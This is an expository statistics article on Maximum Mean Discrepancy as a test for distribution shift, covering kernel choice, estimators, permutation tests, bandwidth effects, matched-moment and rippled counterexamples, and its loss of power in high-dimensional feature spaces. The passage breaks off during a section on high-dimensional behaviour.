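# Maximum Mean Discrepancy as a measure of distribution shift: what it detects, what it misses, and its use in generalisation bounds

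## What Maximum Mean Discrepancy measures

Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, across a chosen family of smooth functions. Statisticians use it to test from samples whether two distributions differ. Machine-learning researchers use it to check whether new data resemble a model's training data and, with further assumptions, to bound the model's error on the new data.

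Suppose a hospital uses a classifier trained on chest scans from one set of machines (the source distribution) to read scans from another (the target distribution). The staff have a few hundred scans of each kind, but usually no confirmed diagnoses yet for the new ones. They want to know whether the scans have changed and whether the classifier still works. MMD can help them detect a change in the scans, but how much that reveals about the classifier depends on the kind of change.

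Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, a hospital starts to see older patients, but a given scan still points to the same diagnosis. Under label shift, the labels become more or less common while the inputs that go with each label stay the same, as when pneumonia spreads in winter but each case still looks the same on a scan. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. For example, doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, and a scan that used to count as positive no longer does.

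The MMD between two sets of unlabelled scans can detect covariate shift, and usually label shift too, because a new mix of diagnoses brings a new mix of scans. Pure concept shift does not change the distribution of scans, so the MMD is zero however badly the classifier now performs. The MMD can also be large without any loss of accuracy, if the inputs move far into a region where the classifier is just as accurate.

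### Kernels and the functions they generate

Two distributions can have the same mean but differ in spread, so comparing sample means is not enough to tell them apart. Comparing the averages of squares, cubes and higher powers can reveal further differences. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the standard reference on MMD, extends this idea by starting from the theorem that two distributions are identical exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. That family of functions is too large to use with finite data. If two samples have no point in common, some continuous function equals 1 on every point of one sample and 0 on every point of the other, even if both samples came from the same distribution. The family has to be large enough to tell distributions apart but small enough that sampling noise does not swamp the result,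 and kernels provide such families.

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where the bandwidth σ sets the distance over which similarity fades. Every point scores 1 against itself. At σ = 1, two points one unit apart score 0.61 and two points three units apart score 0.01. (Some authors leave out the 2, so a "bandwidth of 1" does not always mean the same kernel.) Not every similarity score qualifies. As Schrab (2025), in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*, sets out, k must be symmetric, and for any points xᵢ and any real weights cᵢ the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must never be negative.

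Fixing one argument of the kernel at x gives a function k(x, ·), which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on x. Weighted sums of such functions, together with the limits of these sums, make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The inner product on this space satisfies ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x, y). It follows that the value at x of any function f in the RKHS is its inner product with k(x, ·), so f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. This is called the reproducing property.

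The inner product also gives each function a size, the RKHS norm ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩. A single Gaussian bump has norm 1. For any function of norm 1 and a Gaussian kernel, the reproducing property implies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ √(2 − 2k(x, y)) ≤ ‖x − y‖ / σ,

so the function cannot rise or fall by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. This is the precise sense in which MMD uses "smooth" functions. A function that wiggles faster than the bandwidth allows needs tall bumps of opposite sign side by side, and its norm grows quickly.

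The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average bump, μ(P) = E k(x, ·), with x drawn from P. We estimate it from a sample by averaging the bumps centred on the data points. *Low-Dimensional Embeddings for Gaussian Kernels on Manifolds* (2026) describes μ(P) as the "centroid" of the distribution in the function space. The reproducing property extends from points to distributions, so E f(x) = ⟨f, μ(P)⟩ for every f in the space.

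### Two definitions of one quantity

MMD is the largest difference in average value, between P and Q, over all functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's RKHS:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of [E f(x) − E f(y)], with x from P and y from Q.

Maximum Mean Discrepancy is also the distance between the two mean embeddings, ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖. The average of f under P is the inner product ⟨f, μ(P)⟩, and likewise for Q, so the quantity to maximise is ⟨f, μ(P) − μ(Q)⟩. Among functions f of length 1, this is largest when f points in the same direction as μ(P) − μ(Q), and it then equals the length of that vector.

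The distance form leads to a formula that needs no search over functions. Write the squared length as an inner product and multiply out:

MMD² = ⟨μ(P), μ(P)⟩ + ⟨μ(Q), μ(Q)⟩ − 2⟨μ(P), μ(Q)⟩.

Each mean embedding is an average of bumps, and two bumps multiply to a kernel value, so

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ independent draws from Q. In words: how alike are two draws from P, plus how alike are two draws from Q, minus twice how alike a draw from P is to a draw from Q. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel.

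The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. Up to scaling, its value at a point t is E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), the average similarity of t to draws from P minus its average similarity to draws from Q. It is positive where P has more mass than Q and negative where Q has more, after both are smoothed at the width of the kernel, so a plot of it shows where the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, using 20,000 samples and a bandwidth of 0.5. The two have the same mean and variance, so comparing those would not distinguish them. The witness function is negative in the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

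MMD belongs to a broader class called integral probability metrics, which Müller studied in 1997. Each metric in the class is the largest difference in averages over a chosen family of functions. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) lists some examples: functions with absolute value at most 1 give the total variation distance, and functions with slope at most 1 give the Wasserstein or earth-mover distance. The unit ball of an RKHS gives MMD. Borgwardt and colleagues published a test based on MMD in 2006. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006), a conference paper usually dated 2007, built on that work and proposed two tests, and the 2012 article combined and extended these results. Much of the kernel version's popularity comes from the formula above, which replaces a maximum over infinitely many functions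 with three averages.

### From samples to an estimate

With m points from P and n from Q, the direct estimate replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

MMD²(biased) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums include each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel, and this biases the estimate upwards. The unbiased version leaves out the pairs with i = j and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead. It is right on average, so it is sometimes negative when the true value is near zero.

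The biased and unbiased estimates of MMD² can differ substantially when samples are small. Take the samples {0, 1} and {1, 2} and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. The kernel values are 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2. Within each sample, the average over all four ordered pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. Between the samples, it is (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587. The biased estimate is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.43. The unbiased estimate leaves out the pairs that match a point with itself, which lowers the within-sample averages to 0.607 and the estimate to 0.04. The difference shrinks as the samples grow, but anyone reporting an MMD from small samples has to state which estimator they used.

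Both estimators need the kernel value of every pair of points, so computation time grows with (m + n)². Two samples of 10,000 points have about 200 million distinct pairs. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimator that uses each point only once or twice and runs in linear time, but its result is much noisier.

### The permutation test

An MMD estimate from finite samples is almost never zero, even when P and Q are the same. A two-sample test checks whether the estimate is larger than chance would produce, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, describe the permutation version of this test.

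1. Compute the MMD estimate on the two samples as they stand.
2. Pool all m + n points, shuffle them, call the first m points one sample and the rest the other, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The resulting values show how large the estimate gets when the division into two samples is arbitrary.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, and find the threshold that only this share of the shuffled values exceeds.
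5. Conclude that the distributions differ if the original estimate lies above the threshold.

If P and Q are the same, the original division is as arbitrary as any shuffled one, so its estimate should be typical of the shuffled estimates. The kernel values need computing only once, since a shuffle only changes which sum each value enters. In the four-point example, there are six ways to divide the pool {0, 1, 1, 2} into two pairs. Four of them, including the original, give a biased estimate of 0.43, and the two that set {0, 2} against {1, 1} give 0.35. The original estimate is therefore no evidence that P and Q differ.

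Gretton and colleagues originally used thresholds derived from theory. One of them holds for every distribution and needs no shuffling, but it has to allow for the worst case. For a Gaussian kernel, 50 points per sample and a 5% false-alarm rate, the biased estimate of MMD must exceed 0.69, which is a high threshold, as the example below shows. Permutation is now the usual way to set the threshold, according to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (Wei, Jalali and Sutherland, 2025).

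### One pair of distributions, three values

Since the kernel decides which functions count, the size of an MMD means little without it. For two Gaussian distributions and a Gaussian kernel the expectations have closed forms, which Reddi and colleagues derive. (The tables of Briol, Gessner and colleagues (2025), in *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings*, lead to the same result.) For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), two bell curves of unit variance whose centres lie one unit apart,

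MMD² = 2 √(σ² / (σ² + 2)) × (1 − exp(−1 / (2(σ² + 2)))).

The table shows this at three bandwidths for the same distributions. The last column gives the typical size of the biased estimate when the true MMD is zero, with two samples of 50 points each drawn from N(0, 1). This size follows from the expected value of the squared estimate, 2(1 − E k(x, x′))/50.

| Bandwidth σ | E k(x, x′) | E k(x, y) | MMD | Typical estimate from chance alone, 50 points each |
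|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.489 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At σ = 0.1 the kernel gives almost all pairs a similarity near 0. Even two draws from the same bell curve have an average similarity of only 0.07, so MMD is small. At σ = 10 almost all pairs have a similarity near 1. The witness function is then close to a straight line over the range of the data, and MMD shrinks to roughly the difference in means divided by σ, here 1/10. MMD is largest close to σ = 1.

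The larger MMD at σ = 0.1 does not mean that the distributions are further apart than at σ = 10. At σ = 0.1, chance alone typically yields an estimate of 0.19, which is more than the true MMD of 0.18. At σ = 10, chance yields about 0.02, a fifth of the true value, so the smaller MMD is much stronger evidence that the distributions differ. A Gaussian-kernel MMD cannot exceed √2, but no value below that limit counts as small or large for every kernel. Analysts can interpret an estimate by comparing it with its own permutation values.

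The wide kernel's advantage is also specific to this pair of distributions. If we replace N(1, 1) with N(0, 4), which has the same mean as N(0, 1) but twice the standard deviation, the MMD is 0.31 at σ = 1. At σ = 10 it is only 0.02, because the witness function is nearly straight and its mean barely changes with the spread.

MMD also depends on the dimension of the data. Reddi and colleagues add coordinates in which the two distributions agree, which leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence (an information-theoretic measure of how easily two distributions can be told apart) unchanged. By their formula, when the distributions differ by a shift of one unit in a single coordinate, the MMD at σ = 1 falls from 0.42 with one coordinate to less than 10⁻¹² with 100. Widening the kernel to σ = 10 raises it only to 0.06. Reddi and colleagues point out that the test therefore works less well in high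 dimensions, because the MMD shrinks while the error of its estimate does not. People have sometimes assumed that the test works equally well there because the bound on that error does not depend on dimension.

### The median heuristic

Most users of a Gaussian kernel set the bandwidth by the median heuristic, which takes the median distance between all pairs of points in the pooled samples. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, could not establish where the rule came from, and the earliest use they know of dates from 2009. As the table illustrates, every point resembles only itself as the bandwidth goes to zero, and every point resembles every other as it goes to infinity. In both limits the kernel values don't depend on the data, and a bandwidth in the middle of the observed distances avoids both. Some authors divide the median by √2.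 For N(0, 1) against N(1, 1), with samples of equal size, the bandwidth is about 1.07 without this division and about 0.76 with it, but the MMD hardly changes (0.42 and 0.41).

Garreau and colleagues compared the median heuristic with the bandwidth that maximises a standard criterion for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. When two one-dimensional Gaussians had very different means, the two bandwidths were almost equal, which the researchers could not explain theoretically. When the Gaussians differed in variance, the median heuristic chose too wide a kernel. Reddi and colleagues also found mixed results in high dimensions. For Gaussians with shifted means, the heuristic gave the highest power of any bandwidth they tried, but for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, much larger bandwidths did better. The heuristic can choose a poor bandwidth because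 the median reflects the overall scale of the data, while a change may occur at a different scale. It is a reasonable default for a shift about as wide as the data. For finer shifts, the alternative is to use part of the data to choose a kernel for high power.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

An estimate below the threshold does not show that the data are unchanged, partly because MMD depends on the kernel. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) describes the passage from a distribution to its mean embedding as "lossless" in this case. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because its functions are quadratics. Under this kernel, any two distributions with the same mean and variance have an MMD of exactly zero,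 however much their tails differ, so a test that uses it cannot detect the difference with any amount of data.

With a characteristic kernel the test is consistent, meaning that its power against any given difference approaches 1 as the samples grow. Gretton and colleagues show how little this guarantees at a fixed sample size. Let Q be the distribution that picks uniformly at random from m² points drawn from P. Q is discrete even if P is continuous. Yet a sample of m points from Q contains no repeats more than 60% of the time, and it is then indistinguishable from m fresh draws from P. With m = 1,000, Q is built from a million points. Using more points makes repeats as rare as we like, and the same limitation applies to every two-sample test, whatever its statistic.

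In the ordinary case, the difference is real and the kernel is characteristic, but the samples are too small for that kernel to detect the difference. Wei and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian kernel on raw image pixels, which detects pixel-level changes reasonably well in simple, aligned images such as handwritten digits, but would need huge samples to detect a change in what natural photographs depict. "No significant difference" therefore means that this kernel, at this sample size, did not distinguish the two samples from random divisions of the pooled data. A significant result, in turn, may reflect a difference too small to matter for a model, because with enough data the test flags any difference the kernel can register.

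With a characteristic kernel, MMD is above zero whenever two distributions differ, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero. This can happen even when the distributions differ clearly, if they differ in oscillations finer than the kernel's bandwidth.

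## Pairs of distributions built to look alike

Very different distributions can have an MMD near zero if the difference between them is chosen to suit the kernel. One way to build such a pair is to give both distributions the same low moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). Another is to add ripples to the density that are too fine for the kernel to detect at its bandwidth. Two pairs can also be built to have the same ordinary MMD, even though one pair overlaps heavily and the other barely overlaps. The worked examples below are one-dimensional, so each MMD follows from a short calculation.

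### Matched moments

A fair coin scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails has mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, the same as the standard normal distribution N(0, 1). Their moments first differ at the fourth, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal. A histogram would easily distinguish the two distributions because the coin takes only two values.

Now take the cubic kernel (1 + xy)³, which multiplies out to 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³. In the formula for MMD², the constant cancels and each product xʲyʲ contributes the squared difference between the two j-th moments, so

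MMD² = 3(Δm₁)² + 3(Δm₂)² + (Δm₃)²,

where Δmⱼ is the difference in the j-th moment. For the coin and the normal all three differences are zero, and so is the MMD.

The general version comes from Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*. For data with d coordinates and the kernel (1 + xᵀy/d)³,

MMD² = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

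Here Δμ is the difference in means, M₂ contains the averages of all products of two coordinates, and M₃ contains the averages of all products of three. The identity is exact at every scale of the data. The cubic kernel compares more than means, so a change in covariance with equal means gives a positive MMD. The covariance term has an extra factor of 1/d, but Radzikowski and Modrzejewski warn that the coefficients alone don't determine what a test can detect, because the size of the moments and the sampling noise matter too.

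For any polynomial kernel, however high its degree, there is a distribution on finitely many points whose MMD from N(0, 1) is zero. For degree five, one example is a variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, because it shares its first five moments with N(0, 1).

The Gaussian kernel has no such cut-off. At bandwidth σ = 1, two coin tosses have an average similarity of 0.568, two normal draws 0.577, and a toss and a draw 0.551. This gives an MMD² of 0.044 and an MMD of 0.21, well above the 0.13 that typically arises by chance with 50 points per sample. At σ = 10 the MMD is only 0.00008, and sampling noise would fall to that level only with nearly three million points per sample. A mean shift of 0.0008 standard deviations would produce the same MMD.

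To see why the value collapses, expand the kernel for large σ:

k(x, y) = 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) + ‖x − y‖⁴/(8σ⁴) − …

The constants cancel in MMD², since they enter as 1 + 1 − 2. At the next order, the average squared distance between two draws from P is twice the total variance of P, and likewise for Q. Between a draw from P and one from Q it is the sum of the two total variances plus ‖Δμ‖². The variances cancel too and leave

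MMD² ≈ ‖Δμ‖²/σ².

Differences in covariance affect the squared MMD only at order σ⁻⁴. For two Gaussian distributions with equal means, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski obtain a leading term of ((Δ tr Σ)² + 2‖ΔΣ‖²)/(4σ⁴) for the squared MMD, where Σ is the covariance matrix and tr Σ the total variance. For N(0, 1) against N(0, 4) at σ = 10, this gives an MMD of 0.026, and the exact value is 0.024.

If two one-dimensional distributions first differ in their r-th moment, MMD² shrinks like 1/σ²ʳ as the bandwidth σ grows. For the coin and the normal, r is 4 and the leading term is 0.73/σ⁸. With a very wide Gaussian kernel, MMD² is therefore only weakly sensitive to a difference in spread and almost insensitive to a difference in shape.

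This can lead to poor parameter estimates when fitting a simulator. Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport*, note that Gaussian-kernel MMD tends to a distance between first moments as the bandwidth grows. They also tested an existing method that fits a simulator by choosing the parameters whose output has the smallest MMD to the data. The simulator had four parameters, for location, scale, skewness and tail weight. They generated data from known parameter values, but rounded the points and replaced 5% of them with an outlier. With 1,000 points, the mean squared error of the skewness estimate was 0.31 at a bandwidth of 0.15, 1.9 at 0.30 and 30 at 0.50. The true skewness parameter was 2, so the estimate at 0.50 was useless. Using 5,000 points did not help (the error was 33), and choosing the bandwidth by the median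 heuristic gave about as bad a result. Errors in the other three parameters stayed below 0.08 throughout.

A bandwidth of 0.50 is only half the distribution's scale parameter, far from the wide-bandwidth limit where only the mean matters, so that limit can't fully explain the result. The simulator's output also changes less and less as the skewness parameter grows, which makes large values hard to tell apart. Still, the experiment suggests that information about shape can be lost even at bandwidths not usually considered wide.

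### Fast ripples

Multiplying the density of Q = N(0, 1) by 1 + sin(νx) gives the density of P. This is a valid density because it is never negative and the added term integrates to zero, since the normal density is even and the sine is odd. The ripples get closer together as ν increases, and at ν = 10 their peaks are about 0.63 apart.

The event sin(10x) > 0 has probability 50% under Q and 82% under P. The total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event, is therefore about 0.32. (Some authors instead define it as the largest difference in expectation over functions with absolute value at most 1, which gives twice this value.) Anyone who knew to check that event could tell P from Q with a few dozen draws.

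The MMD of this pair follows from a second formula for the same quantity, which Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, derive for kernels that depend only on x − y:

MMD² = ∫ |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω).

Here φ_P(ω) is the average of exp(iωx) under P, a Fourier transform that measures how strongly P oscillates at frequency ω. (φ_P is called the characteristic function of P, which is different from a characteristic kernel.) Λ, the Fourier transform of the kernel, sets the weight of each frequency. For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, Λ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ, so a wide kernel puts nearly all its weight on low frequencies.

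For the rippled pair, the difference between the two Fourier transforms consists of two bumps, one around ν and one around −ν:

|φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² = ¼ [exp(−(ω − ν)²) + exp(−(ω + ν)²) − 2 exp(−ω² − ν²)].

At σ = 1, the remaining step is to average this over ω drawn from N(0, 1). Each of the first two terms averages to exp(−ν²/3)/√3. The third, without its factor of −2, averages to exp(−ν²)/√3. Adding them up gives

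MMD² = (1/(2√3)) (exp(−ν²/3) − exp(−ν²)) = 0.289 (exp(−ν²/3) − exp(−ν²)).

The table compares this with the total variation distance. The last column gives the number of points per sample at which chance alone would typically produce an estimate as large as the true MMD.

| ν | Distance between peaks | Total variation | MMD at σ = 1 | Points per sample for chance to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 8 |
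| 3 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.32 | 0.008 | 12,000 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

From ν = 3 onwards the total variation barely moves, while the MMD falls by a factor of almost four million. Sriperumbudur and colleagues offer another way to picture this. For a Gaussian kernel, MMD is proportional to the L2 distance between the two densities after adding independent normal noise to every draw. At σ = 1 that noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, which almost completely smooths away peaks 0.63 apart.

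The definition of MMD as a maximum over functions leads to the same conclusion. The function sin(10x) has an average of 0 under Q and 0.5 under P. But for any function in the RKHS, the gap between its two averages is at most its norm times the MMD. A function in the RKHS with a gap of 0.5 must therefore have a norm of at least 16 million, far above the definition's limit of 1.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues tested a similar construction with samples. They added ripples of half the height to a uniform and to a normal distribution, drew 1,000 points from each distribution in a pair, and averaged the estimate of MMD² over 100 repetitions. The average fell towards zero as the ripples' frequency rose, with both a Gaussian and a triangular kernel.

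A narrower kernel can detect the ripple. At σ = 0.1 and ν = 10 the MMD is 0.15, while two samples of 1,000 points from the same distribution typically give only 0.04. But if the ripples are ten times finer, the MMD at σ = 0.1 is only 3 × 10⁻¹². The shape of the kernel matters as well as its width. The Laplace kernel exp(−|x − y|) has a sharp peak at zero distance, and its frequency weights fall off only like 1/(1 + ω²), far more slowly than a Gaussian's. On the ripple at ν = 10 it gives an MMD of 0.053. Two samples from the same distribution typically give that value at about 400 points each, compared with 9 × 10¹⁴ for the wider Gaussian kernel. The Laplace kernel's MMD also goes to zero as ν grows, roughly in proportion to 1/ν.

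### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a bounded, continuous kernel on Euclidean space that depends only on x − y is characteristic if and only if the support of its frequency weights Λ is the whole space, meaning that every band of frequencies, however narrow, receives some weight. The sinc kernel, sin(βx)/x, fails because it puts no weight on frequencies above β. The researchers add a ripple whose frequencies all lie above β to a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails), and the sinc kernel's MMD between the original and rippled distributions is exactly zero.

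Gaussian, Laplace and triangular kernels all meet the condition, which requires some weight in every frequency band but sets no minimum. The triangular kernel has zero weight at isolated frequencies, but it is still characteristic because every band around them has some weight. In the sampling experiment, the estimates for this kernel fell sharply whenever the ripple's frequency matched one of those isolated frequencies, and recovered at slightly higher frequencies.

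A general theorem states that, for any ε > 0, there are distinct distributions P and Q with an MMD below ε. It holds on a compact space (in Euclidean space, a closed and bounded region), under conditions on the kernel that do not exclude characteristic ones. This statement alone is weak, since replacing a billionth of Q with something else also gives a distinct distribution with a tiny MMD from Q. The proof establishes more, because it constructs pairs that stay far apart however small ε is.

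The proof uses the kernel's eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, …, which typically run from smooth to wiggly. Each has an eigenvalue λₗ, its weight in the kernel, and these eigenvalues fall towards zero. Sriperumbudur and colleagues add τφₗ to the density of Q, for a small τ, along with a constant that keeps the total area at 1. The average of φₗ under the new distribution then differs from its average under Q by nearly τ, however large l is, but the MMD shrinks to zero as l grows because λₗ does. The fast ripple applies the same idea to the whole real line, with sine waves in place of eigenfunctions.

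A characteristic kernel gives distinct distributions a nonzero MMD, but it sets no lower limit on the MMD of distributions that differ by a given amount in total variation, so no single sample size is enough to distinguish all of them. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also show that for some kernels, such as a Gaussian kernel on a compact region, MMD tends to zero exactly when the average of every fixed continuous function converges to its average under the limiting distribution. By that standard, distributions with ripples of increasing frequency approach the original, because the ripples cancel out in each of those averages. Total variation is stricter because it allows a different function at each frequency, such as one that follows the ripple. The standard that matters for a model depends on whether its loss could also follow the ripple, which the section on bounding target error discusses.

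### Equal values for unequal differences

A characteristic kernel also does not guarantee that pairs with the same MMD are equally far apart. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Kernel Distribution Closeness Testing* using the length of the mean embedding. For a Gaussian kernel, the squared length ‖μ(P)‖² = E k(x, x′) approaches 1 when P is tightly concentrated and 0 when P is spread thinly. They plot pairs of distributions that all have an MMD² of 0.15 at σ = 1 but different embedding lengths. Pairs with longer embeddings have smaller p-values in the two-sample test, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large MMD estimate less often.

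Two pairs of Gaussians illustrate the size of the effect. Within each pair, the Gaussians have the same standard deviation but different means, and I chose the means so that both pairs have an MMD² of 0.15.

| | Wide pair | Narrow pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each curve | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shift between centres | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.91 | 4.0 |
| Squared length of each mean embedding | 0.577 | 0.990 |
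| MMD | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Typical estimate from chance alone, 50 points each | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The wide curves overlap for most of their area, while the narrow ones hardly touch. Both pairs have the same MMD because, at σ = 1, MMD depends on the size of the shift relative to the kernel's bandwidth as well as to the spread of the data. The chance level depends on 1 − ‖μ(P)‖², which acts as a variance in the function space. This variance is 43 times smaller for the narrow pair, so the same MMD is far stronger evidence of a difference.

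This matters when comparing one pair of distributions with another, but it matters little when testing only whether two distributions are identical, because the permutation test sets its threshold from the data at hand. Zhou and colleagues study a problem of the first kind, distribution closeness testing, where the goal is to decide whether two distributions are further apart than some tolerance ε. The tolerance can come from a reference pair, such as two image collections between which a classifier still works well. The test then checks whether a new pair is further apart than the reference pair, which requires a given MMD value to indicate roughly the same degree of difference for both pairs.

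Their remedy is norm-adaptive MMD (NAMMD), which for a Gaussian kernel is

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − ‖μ(P)‖² − ‖μ(Q)‖²).

Longer embeddings make the denominator smaller and NAMMD larger. For other kernels, the 4 in the denominator becomes 4K, where K is an upper limit on the kernel's values. The definition therefore does not cover unbounded kernels, such as the cubic kernel on unbounded data. If the kernel is characteristic, NAMMD, like MMD, is zero only when the distributions are identical.

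Zhou and colleagues prove that, when the new pair has longer embeddings than the reference pair, a closeness test based on NAMMD will with high probability reject whenever the MMD test correctly rejects. For a certain range of sample sizes, it also has a probability of at least 1/65 of rejecting when the MMD test does not. They compared the two tests with the same kernel on five datasets, from synthetic mixtures to images. Average power rose from 92.8% with MMD to 95.5% with NAMMD at a tolerance of 0.3, and from 97.3% to 97.6% at 0.1. The gains are modest, and the researchers chose the pairs by their NAMMD values, which may favour NAMMD.

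The gains are modest because both squared lengths lie between 0 and 1. The denominator therefore lies between 2 and 4, and the adjustment changes the ratio between two pairs' values by at most a factor of two. In the example above, NAMMD is 0.053 for the wide pair and 0.074 for the narrow one. The order is now right, but the gap is much smaller than in total variation. For the ripple at ν = 10, MMD² is about 10⁻¹⁵ and NAMMD is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

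## What default kernels miss in image, audio and music features

Developers of generative models often use a trained neural network to compute a feature vector for each item in a set of generated images, audio clips or tunes and in a set of real ones. They then report a distance between the two sets of vectors, and a smaller distance counts as a better model. Two of these distances are estimates of squared MMD with a fixed kernel. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the cubic kernel on features from the Inception image classifier. The Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), introduced in 2025, uses a Gaussian kernel on audio features and sets the bandwidth by the median heuristic. These feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and in that many dimensions a kernel can miss large differences, even ones that weren't designed to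 be hard to detect.

### The same shift in more dimensions

If the first coordinate of a d-dimensional standard normal distribution, N(0, I), is shifted to have mean 1, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and shifted distributions is 1/2 for every d. An analyst who knew which coordinate to check would need about 21 points from each distribution to detect the shift with 90% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, whatever the dimension.

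The MMD test has to use all the coordinates. Two draws from N(0, I) have an average squared distance of 2d, so the median heuristic sets σ² close to 2d. The closed form for one-dimensional Gaussians extends to

MMD² = 2 (σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2) × (1 − exp(−1/(2(σ² + 2)))).

At σ² = 2d, the first factor approaches exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 as d grows, and the second is approximately 1/(4d). MMD² is therefore about 0.30/d.

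| Dimension d | Bandwidth σ | KL divergence | MMD | Points per sample for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | about 40 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.055 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.017 | about 280 |

At this bandwidth the test is nearly a comparison of the two sample means, and the last column treats it as one. The required sample size grows more slowly than it would if only MMD shrank, because the noise shrinks too. With n points per sample, the random error in the unbiased estimate of MMD² falls like 1/(n√d), while MMD² itself falls like 1/d. The ratio of MMD² to this error is about n/√(8d), so the sample size has to grow roughly in proportion to √d.

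Whether power falls with dimension depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the mean shifts by 1 in every coordinate, the KL divergence is d/2 and the problem gets easier as d grows. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues point out that Gretton and colleagues used such a shift in one of their 2012 experiments and found that power hardly fell. They propose comparing power across dimensions only on "fair" alternatives, where the KL divergence between the two distributions stays constant. For Gaussians with a unit shift in one coordinate, they tested up to 2,000 dimensions with bandwidths from 1 to d, and power fell at every bandwidth. MMD² shrinks polynomially with d if the bandwidth grows at least as fast as √d, and exponentially if it grows more slowly.

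A change in spread is harder still to detect. When one coordinate has variance 4 instead of 1, MMD² at the median bandwidth falls as 1/d². By the same comparison with the noise, the required sample size grows as d^(3/2), so ten times as many dimensions require about thirty times as many points. When Ramdas and colleagues tested this case, power was already falling at every bandwidth within the first 35 dimensions.

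Constant KL divergence is a reasonable standard because it limits how well any test could do. It also keeps the evidence for a change fixed, however many coordinates there are. But a new camera or microphone may well alter most of a network's features at once, and the evidence then grows with the number of features, as in the example that Ramdas and colleagues reject as artificially easy. Fair alternatives, which hold KL divergence constant, show how much power a test loses when uninformative coordinates are added.

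### Why means and total variance dominate

The squared distance between two points is a sum over coordinates, so in high dimensions its random variation is small relative to its size. For two draws from N(0, I) with d = 1,000, it averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 89. A Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth is close to a straight line over that narrow range. To a first approximation, MMD² then depends only on three typical squared distances:

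- within P: 2 tr Σ_P
- within Q: 2 tr Σ_Q
- between P and Q: tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q + ‖Δμ‖²

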